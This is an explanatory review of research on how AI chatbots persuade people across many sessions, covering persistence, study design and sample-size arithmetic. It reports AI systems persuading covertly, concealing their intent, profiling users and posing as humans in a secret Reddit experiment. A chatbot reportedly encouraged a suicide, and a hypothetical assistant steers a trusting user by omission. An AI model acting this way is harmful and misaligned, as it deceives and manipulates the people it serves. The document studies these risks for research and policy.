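# Persuasion by AI systems over many sessions: memory, trust and user resistance

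## What it means for an AI system to persuade someone over many sessions

Researchers who study AI persuasion measure how far a conversation with a chatbot changes what a person believes, wants or does. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Most experiments cover a single conversation of around ten minutes, but many people use the same assistant for months, and some assistants store information about them between conversations.

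A bakery owner might start using an assistant to write to her suppliers and mention in the first conversation that she opposes a higher minimum wage. If the assistant argues for one that day, it has only her last few messages to work with, and she has no particular reason to believe it. By the eighth week, it has a record that her best baker left for a competitor who paid more, so it can build an argument on her own experience. It has also been right about her tax return and her broken oven, and she has stopped checking its answers. If she dismissed one argument in week two, it can try another in week five. It can also wait until she asks for help with a job advertisement that nobody has answered, when the case for higher pay may seem to her like ordinary business advice.

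Burtell and Woodside (2023) pointed out in *Artificial Influence* that a chatbot does not tire and can check in with a user as often as works best, for instance to get the user to exercise. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) added in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that long interactions allow persuasion in small steps, some of them too small for the user to notice.

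### Terms and units

A *turn* is one message from the user or the system. A *session* is one continuous conversation, and a new session starts when the user comes back after a break of hours or days. *Persistent memory* is information about a user that a system stores and uses in later sessions. It can be as simple as summaries of past conversations. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of all earlier sessions for one group and retained nothing for a control group.

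*Trust* here means a user's willingness to accept what the system says without checking it. The bakery owner has reason to trust the assistant because of its good record on tax returns, but that record is weak evidence of how fairly it treats wage policy. *Resistance* is anything a user does or feels that reduces a persuasive effect, such as arguing back, doubting the source or leaving.

People may resist persuasion by an AI less than persuasion by another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation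 is that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they assume its position is fixed. The effect could be smaller for convictions that matter to people, since a view about exercise times is easy to give up.

In *overt persuasion*, the conversation is explicitly or obviously about the view the system argues for. In *stealth persuasion*, the system argues for a view during ordinary use without saying that it aims to do so. The bakery owner's assistant would be doing this if it worked the wage argument into advice on hiring. Users often don't notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote particular products to people who were choosing what to buy. Only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent.

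Researchers report the size of an effect in percentage points or standard deviations (SD). On a 0–100 scale of agreement, a shift of 10 percentage points means that the average answer moved from, say, 40 to 50. Many people may have moved a little without any of them changing sides. On a yes/no question, a 10-point shift means that ten more people in every hundred say yes. The SD is the usual spread of answers in a group, and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales. If the SD on a 0–100 scale is 25 points, a shift of 0.36 SD equals 9 points. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports that one overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes/no policy question, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD, or 1 point.

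### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define it as influence that a person can at least in theory resist. This distinguishes it from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

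Within persuasion they distinguish two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment, and their full definition of a manipulative output has three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
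- It is likely to degrade the user's autonomy or the quality of the user's decision-making.

Some writers define persuasion narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A broader definition, which includes any way of changing someone's opinion, suits the experiments better because a shift on an opinion scale doesn't show how the chatbot caused it.

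The distinction concerns the process, and a sound process can still end badly. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone might use good reasons to persuade an adult to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and also body-shame the same client.

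Over months of use, rational persuasion becomes even harder to distinguish from manipulation. Everything the assistant tells the bakery owner about wages may be true, and each statement on its own would count as rational persuasion. But if it only ever brings up evidence on one side, and never discloses that it is trying to change her mind, she can't examine how that evidence was selected. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. So deciding whether a system manipulated someone over many sessions requires considering the whole series, including what the user knew about the system's aim.

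### Where the persuasive aim comes from

In the simplest case, someone instructs the AI system to persuade. In most experiments, researchers write this instruction into the prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation starts. A political campaign or a shop could do the same.

Training can also push a system towards influence. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes a scoring model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user's opinion. At each step, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. Among openly available models, this added 2.3 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 7.3. The chatbots also had instructions to persuade, so the experiment does not show what selecting replies this way would do by itself.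 A company could create a similar pressure without intending to change opinions. If it rewards a chatbot for sales, replies that change what customers want will tend to score well.

A system can also shift views without anyone intending it. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after a six-week conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. In less extreme cases, a model may have a slant that nobody chose and pass on a little of it in many answers. Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become its users' biases.

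The remedy depends on where the aim came from. A ban on instructing chatbots to persuade voters would cover the campaign, but not a slant that the bakery owner's assistant picked up in training.

### What one conversation does

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments provide the largest body of evidence on immediate effects. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 0–100 scale, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The statements covered 707 issues. The manuscript reports 76,977 participants, while Simon reports more than 42,000, most likely because many people took part more than once.

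Opinions moved by around 10 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Simon compares this to someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Conversations were more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by a further 3.6 points, a gain of 52%. For the older GPT-4o, the gain was 41%. Facts mattered more than rhetorical technique, and models told to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

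Candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies, since most voters already have a view of them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot promoting one side or the other in three national elections. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts that at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

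Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten respondents in those countries switched their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. In the same article, David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they will.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that large language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

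Whether AI persuades better than people do is a separate question, and the answer has changed with the models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely. Analysed together, the choice of model, the format and the topic accounted for most of that variation, but this is weak evidence because there were only 12 estimates. The average is a poor guide to how well a current model persuades in live conversation, because seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the literature search ended in May 2025.

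In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported a much tougher comparison, between recent models and a range of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Policy conversations had a median length of 14 minutes and six exchanges. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI beat them by 4.6 points. AI beat 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

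The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence.

Much of the AI's lead over human debaters in the policy conversations appears to come from its faster, longer replies. These averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

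This matters for persuasion over months, because a human with weeks to spare can also make many arguments. The experiment also paired people with strangers, and the researchers say that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. By week eight, the bakery owner's assistant is no longer a stranger to her, and the experiment did not test how that familiarity affects its persuasiveness.

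Results like these may not carry over to ordinary life. Researchers paid the participants to take part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of comparable effects in the real world, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an existing view is harder still. But one conversation may be too short a test. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a small set of interactions is unlikely to overturn a strongly held view, and that researchers may need to follow people over many interactions and long periods.

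Few experiments have studied persuasion over many sessions. Two months of conversation can move the bakery owner further than ten minutes would only if the first change of opinion lasts or later sessions add to it. Wages also have to come up often enough, and she has to take in the argument when they do. The assistant has to remember what it learned in earlier sessions and, if the persuasion is deliberate, keep to a plan between them. Her trust has to outweigh any resistance she builds up. Two further questions are whether she ends up better or worse off and what developers and lawmakers could do to protect her.

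## Why most experiments stop after one conversation

Most experiments on AI persuasion fit into one short online survey. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is typical, although its outcome was unusual: chatbots tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The procedure had six steps:

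1. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at about £12 an hour.
2. Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales.
3. Software assigned each participant at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation about a neutral subject such as recycling.
4. Participants talked with the chatbot for seven minutes on average.
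5. They rated the petition and the organisation again, and could then sign the petition.
6. The researchers debriefed them, which means explaining afterwards what a study was for.

Researchers randomly choose who gets the persuasive conversation, so the two groups start out alike on average, in both their politics and their mood that day. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. Comparing people only with their own earlier answers would be less reliable, because many people answer the same question differently the second time even without a persuasive conversation.

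The design is also quick. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 8,000 usable responses in six days in September 2025, and only 4% of participants dropped out after random assignment. Researchers can compare more models or instructions by splitting the sample into more groups. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle (2025) compared a language model to a very well-trained confederate, the actor who plays a part in a psychology experiment. The model can vary the argument while keeping the tone and format steady, and it costs very little.

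Measuring opinions twice is also better than asking people how persuasive a message seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticised OpenAI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* for judging the political persuasiveness of its o1 model mainly by raters' impressions. Such impressions rarely match how much a message changes opinions.

### What goes wrong over weeks

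People drop out of longer studies. In an experiment on immigration policy by Chen and colleagues, 5,198 people took part and 3,412 answered a second survey five weeks later, a loss of 34%. If people leave at random, the results only become less precise, but if the persuasion drives them away, the results are also biased. Suppose a chatbot moves 80% of its users 5 points towards its view and irritates the other 20% so much that they move 10 points away. The true average effect is 2 points, but if the irritated users quit before the last survey, the researchers will measure 5. Researchers can check whether the chatbot and control groups lost similar people, and they can keep surveying participants who no longer use the chatbot.

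Outside events also change opinions. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-generated material could protect American voters against false claims about elections, and the November 2024 presidential election took place between their two surveys. A control group corrects for news that affects everyone equally, but not for news that changes how well the arguments work. If several bakeries closed in a city that had just raised its minimum wage, the bakery owner's assistant would have a harder case to make that month.

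Some changes come from using a chatbot repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the sessions went on, including the group whose chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. Without that group, the researchers might have attributed the change to memory.

The chatbot may also change during the study, sometimes under the same name. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models on British political issues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. If a company swapped one for the other halfway through a study, it would change the treatment.

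The answers that commercial products give can change within days. Just before the midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton researchers asked ChatGPT about Senate races through the accounts of 160 users (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They repeated the exercise with 167 users about ten days later (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026). Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information, but afterwards none did. When users named a priority and asked who best matched it, ChatGPT picked a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it. OpenAI may not have changed the model, because the election was over by the second round and the researchers had worded those questions in the past tense.

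Researchers can avoid unexpected updates by using one fixed version of a model through an API, which lets their own software send it questions. But the model then lacks many of the public app's features, including the memory of earlier conversations that a long-term study most needs to examine.

Participants who answer the same questions about the minimum wage every week will also soon suspect what the study is about. They may then give the answer they think the researchers want, or resist giving it. Hiding the questions among others helps, and researchers can check afterwards how well it worked. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from an assistant with a hidden incentive, and the researchers asked them what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve before telling them.

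### Covert experiments and consent

The surest way to stop participants guessing is not to tell them they are in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted. For each post, the system drafted sixteen replies and a language model picked the best. To personalise replies, other language models guessed a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own.

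The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The experiment had ended before the backlash, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, although they describe the backlash as having halted it. The researchers withdrew their draft paper. It would have been limited evidence anyway, because a user's mark that a comment changed their view doesn't show how much the view changed or whether the change lasted.

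Getting full consent in advance would reveal what the study is testing, so a common compromise is to tell people when they join that the researchers will explain its exact purpose at the end. In the hidden-incentive experiment, participants first learned about the incentive and judged the advice again, and then received the full explanation.

Debriefing is harder after eight weeks, because the bakery owner could not easily sort the views she formed herself from those her assistant encouraged. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that most guidance on debriefing assumes a single false article or post and may not be enough for a conversation that adapts to the user. They also worry about the transcripts. Months of personal conversation can identify someone even after researchers remove the name.

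### How large a study has to be

A study can overcome all these problems and still be too small. For two equal groups, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n) SD,

where n is the number of people in each group who finish. The term √(2/n) is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces between the groups' averages. The 2.8 combines two conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm (which contributes 1.96) and an 80% chance of catching an effect that really exists (0.84).

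Measuring participants' opinions at the start of a study lets researchers detect smaller effects. If those opinions explain 75% of the variance in the final answers, adjusting for them leaves only 25% as noise, which halves the smallest detectable effect because √0.25 = 0.5.

| People per group | Smallest detectable effect | If earlier answers explain 75% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.22 SD | 0.11 SD |
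| 1,000 | 0.125 SD | 0.063 SD |
| 9,800 | 0.04 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 39,200 | 0.02 SD | 0.01 SD |

The 75% figure is optimistic for a single question, because it requires a correlation of about 0.87 between earlier and later answers. Averaging several questions on the same subject makes the figure more realistic.

Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Kalla found an effect of 0.36 SD for one overt conversation, which can be detected with about 120 people per group. If an assistant shifted opinions by 0.02 SD a week, researchers would need 39,200 people per group to detect one week's shift, or 9,800 if participants' earlier answers predicted their later ones well.

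Waiting helps if the weekly shifts add up. Eight of them would total 0.16 SD, which a study could detect with about 600 people per group. But if half of the accumulated change fades before each new shift, the total levels off just below 0.04 SD. The study then needs 9,800 people per group again, or about 2,450 if people's earlier answers predict their later ones well.

Larger, longer experiments cost much more. At £12 an hour, paying 240 people for a 15-minute experiment costs about £720. To finish with 2,450 people per group after losing a third of them, researchers would have to recruit around 3,700 for each. Paying both groups for 15 minutes a week over eight weeks would cost nearly £180,000.

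By the same arithmetic, the eight-week field experiment could detect an effect of about 0.12 SD if its 3,160 participants were split evenly into three groups, or 0.06 SD if their earlier answers also predicted their later ones well. Its estimate for stealth persuasion, 0.034 SD, is below both. So the experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't easily distinguish a very small effect from none.

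### What before-and-after scores miss

Measuring someone's opinion only before and after a conversation shows how far it moved but not when. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace, a research platform that also tracks opinions during the conversation. Participants discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which argued against whichever side they leaned towards. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the chatbot's messages, and at the end.

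An analysis of 84 participants' ratings found two clusters. The ratings of 44 people moved by about 4 points on average, while those of the other 40 moved by about 44. The second group's ratings changed mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back. The average change across all participants was about 23 points, which isn't typical of either cluster.

A study over many sessions has the same problem over a longer period. After eight weeks, two groups of users might both have moved 5 points from where they began, one because an early jump is wearing off and the other because a slow change is still growing. By week sixteen they could be far apart. Asking users more often would reveal the difference, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions may encourage people to stick to their earlier answers. They also call their findings provisional because the samples were small.

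### Simulated users

Because human participants are expensive and drop out, some researchers use *simulated users*, language models that play the person being persuaded. Researchers can run eight weeks of sessions with a simulated user in an afternoon, but the results are useful only if persuasion changes the model's stated views the way it changes people's.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulated users can respond more to bare repetition than to argument. They compared GPT-5's arguments with a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. In one case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved a simulated user by less than one point out of 100, while the useless persuader moved it by 89. Across 27 claims and six persuaders, the useless one ranked second with one type of simulated user and first with another.

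They then built a simulated user that keeps an explicit set of related beliefs. It splits each message into claims and adjusts the probabilities of the relevant beliefs before replying. With this version, the useless persuader came last. Another language model rated the new simulated user's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for the ordinary version.

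The improvement was much smaller when the researchers tested how well the modified version reproduced individual people's changes of belief. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary version. It also leaves out trust between the user and the persuader, so researchers studying persuasion over months can use it to try out ideas but still need to test them on people.

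### Opinions and actions

Politicians and companies usually want people to act, and a change of opinion may predict action poorly. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

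The effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with the effect on petition signing, at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Facts about the issue worked well on opinions but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and signing rose mainly among those who did.

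The comparisons used only 15 and eight data points, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Signing a petition is also easy. Still, the results give long-term studies good reason to measure both attitudes and actions. After eight weeks, the bakery owner might say in a survey that she still opposes a higher minimum wage but have raised her bakers' pay, or she might now support the policy but have done nothing about it.

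### Are short trials the wrong tool?

Wardle and colleagues think the field's reliance on short randomised trials has narrowed its idea of persuasion. Communication researchers treat persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and depends on what people make of the speaker. Wardle and colleagues also argue that a chatbot trial cannot control the treatment it tests, because every conversation is different, whereas everyone in a leaflet trial gets the same leaflet. In DebunkBot, a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, one paragraph of instructions led to 1.4 million words of replies.

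Wardle and colleagues also read the transcripts for signs of resistance. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one wrote "I can't argue with a computer". Trying to persuade these people may have hardened their views, but this can't be seen in an average change in opinion. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to add interviews, close reading of transcripts and studies over longer periods.

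Defenders of trials can reply that random assignment doesn't require identical conversations. Psychotherapy patients don't all have the same conversation either, and a trial can still show whether offering therapy helps. Researchers can also randomly vary the instructions to learn which ones matter, as they did with the persuasion strategies above. And a transcript can't show what the same person would have believed without the conversation. Wardle and colleagues accept much of this and say that trials will remain essential.

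Their criticism is strongest against trials that are short and measure only opinions, but randomised trials don't have to be designed that way. The eight-week field experiment, for example, was randomised. The better response is to keep random assignment, run trials for longer and measure more than opinions.

### What an adequate long-term study needs

- A control group that uses the same assistant, with the same memory, for the same number of weeks, but without the instruction to persuade. Another group could have a single overt conversation, to give a sense of scale.
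- Real use. Participants should bring their own tax returns and job advertisements and be free to change the subject or stop. Paid surveys skip the problem of reaching people at all, as Chen and colleagues point out.
- Repeated measures of opinions and actions, with the questions that matter mixed in among others. A random part of the sample should answer only at the start and the end, which would reveal whether the repeated questions changed anyone's answers.
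- A delayed follow-up at least a month after the persuasion stops, covering people who gave up on the assistant as well as those who kept using it.
- Logs of which model version replied, how often the subject came up and what the assistant said about it. Otherwise, a result near zero could mean that the arguments failed or that the assistant hardly ever made them.
- A debriefing that first asks participants what they think the assistant was trying to do. The researchers should then tell them, show them the passages in which it argued for its view, and let them withdraw their data.

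## How long a changed opinion lasts and what a further conversation adds

Suppose a conversation moves the bakery owner 10 points towards a higher minimum wage, and 4 of those points are left a month later. The *persistence* of the change is then 40%:

persistence = later effect ÷ immediate effect

The immediate and later effects are both differences from a control group, and researchers should calculate them from the same people. If they compared everyone's immediate answers with the later answers of only those who came back, they could mistake a difference caused by dropout for a fading effect.

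How far repeated conversations can move her depends on how long each change lasts. If each of eight weekly conversations moved her 10 points and none of the change faded, she would move 80 points in total. If each change faded completely within a week, she would be only 10 points from her original view after the eighth conversation, the same as after the first.

### Political opinions after one month and after ten

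For a 2025 article, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o about British politics. The conversations' immediate effect on their opinions had shrunk to 36% of its original size in the first round, which covered ten issues, and to 42% in the second, which covered a much wider range. These figures include only people who answered both surveys.

David Rand, who worked on that research and on the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, gave the press a higher figure. Vanguard reports him saying that around half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and one-third in the United States. He most likely rounded 42% up to half for Britain, and the manuscript's numbers are safer to use. If one-third remained in the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot's gain of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters would have shrunk to about 1.3 points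 after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI with debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants, about 69% of those in the policy experiments, rate their opinions again. For most of them, around ten months had passed. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

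People who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so dropout probably doesn't explain AI's remaining lead. The researchers also argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to attribute to participants telling them what they wanted to hear. However, when participants got a new chance to donate to charity about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect.

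Fading on this scale is normal for political persuasion. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) says that research on persuasion over weeks or months typically finds little or no lasting change, and cites a 2013 article by Hill and colleagues on mass communication. Canvassing is an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. In *deep canvassing*, the canvasser draws out and listens to a person's views before arguing.

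AI systems do not seem to gain much from imitating deep canvassing. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use it moved opinions less than models simply told to be persuasive. That result concerns only the immediate effect, and a smaller change could still last longer.

### Changes that did not fade

Some of the changes a chatbot made to people's beliefs lasted. In the DebunkBot experiments, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic.

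In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief in the theory by 16.8 points on a 0–100 scale, relative to the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change. The estimated change over the two months was 0.03 points (confidence interval −2.2 to 2.3). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate effect.

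*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not screen participants in the way the article described, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and they still report an effect at two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

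Other reports of lasting change cover shorter periods. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Two weeks later, the effect was 102% of its original size, but even with 400 participants, the confidence interval for the change since the conversation included a loss of nearly half the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that was about a fifth larger after two weeks than at first. Because only around 50 people took part, chance is a better explanation for the increase than a real strengthening of the effect.

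An AI may also make people less certain of an opinion without changing their minds. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 challenge, reinforce or neutrally discuss the political views of 1,293 adults. GPT-4 was better at lowering confidence (by about 4 points on average) than at raising it, and the loss persisted when the researchers asked again 10 to 21 days later. The bakery owner might still oppose a higher minimum wage after such a conversation, but be less sure.

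### One opinion over eighteen weeks

Sheen measured the same opinion four times after a conversation, which shows more clearly how the change faded. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, and participants could reply three times. Depending on the group, the chatbot used utilitarian arguments (about the total benefit), deontological arguments (about rights and duties), emotional appeals or stories. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead.

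Of the 632 people who began the experiment, 499 answered after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen weeks, a loss of 45%. Sheen suspects that people's views on kidney markets affected whether they dropped out.

The chatbot's effect relative to the control group was 0.42 SD immediately, 0.26 SD after one week and 0.14 SD after seven. About 62% of the initial effect therefore remained after one week and 33% after seven, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero at both seven and eighteen weeks.

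Sheen's own conclusions are more optimistic because they rest mainly on comparing each group with its own starting point. By that measure, only the stories still had a significant effect after seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer. Their effect was barely significant (p = 0.045, with a threshold of 0.05), that of the utilitarian arguments narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and all four effects were similar in size (0.14 to 0.22 SD). A direct test found no significant difference between the groups in how opinions changed.

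By week eighteen, the remaining participants who had talked to the chatbot rated kidney markets at 4.27 on a nine-point scale, up from 3.95, while the control group's rating fell from 3.61 to 3.57. A lasting effect is plausible, but too few people were left to establish it.

A second experiment used GPT-4o and added free trade as a topic. A week later, 678 of the 867 participants answered again, and the effect had fallen from 0.36 SD to 0.13 SD, which was also indistinguishable from zero. So about 62% of the effect remained after a week in the first experiment and about 36% in the second, though both estimates are quite uncertain.

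### Why some changes last

Sheen attributes lasting change to *active processing*. People in a conversation have to put their views into words and answer objections, so they think harder about an argument than if they only read it. This explanation draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo that opinions formed through careful thought outlast those based on superficial cues, such as how attractive the speaker is. However, Sheen had no group that read the same arguments without replying, so the experiments can't show that replying mattered.

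Hackenburg and colleagues found that after ten months, AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had. This doesn't fit the theory easily. The AI's long, rapid replies may have left people less opportunity to think of objections than the debaters' did, in which case its effect should have faded faster under the theory.

Some evidence supports vivid memory as an explanation. In Sheen's second experiment, people who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so vividness accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Sheen also measured vividness at the same time as the later opinion, so people may have remembered the conversation vividly because it changed their minds.

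How accurately people remembered the argument made no difference to how long their changed opinion lasted. New facts could still be what persuades people, since someone can revise a belief on learning a fact and then forget the fact. The bakery owner could forget every figure the assistant gave her about wages and keep the opinion she formed from them.

New facts may also explain why changes in conspiracy beliefs faded so much less than changes in political opinions. Costello and colleagues' chatbot addressed the specific evidence behind each person's belief. Someone who has heard a good explanation of the strange shadows in a moon landing photograph may come across few reasons in ordinary life to start doubting again. But the bakery owner will hear about the minimum wage from newspapers, other employers and her own staff, and some of what she hears will push her back towards her old view.

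A conversation might also change how people judge later claims. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment on theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Two months later, after a second attempt, people who had discussed the first attempt with a chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second. The chatbot could not have rebutted those theories in advance. The researchers attribute the effect to the critical thinking and caution that the chatbot encouraged.

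### Adding up weekly conversations

With an estimate of persistence, one can work out what a series of conversations would do in the simplest case. Let *e* be the effect of one conversation and *r* the share of the accumulated change that survives until the next. After the first session, the total is e. By the second session re is left, and the new conversation adds e, which makes e + re. After n sessions the total is

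E = e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying both sides by r shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first and last terms, so E − rE = e − erⁿ, and therefore

E = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Take an effect of 10 points per conversation and 40% persistence over four weeks. If the same share fades every week, then r⁴ = 0.4 and r is about 0.795. Eight weekly sessions give

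E = 10 × (1 − 0.795⁸) / (1 − 0.795) ≈ 41 points

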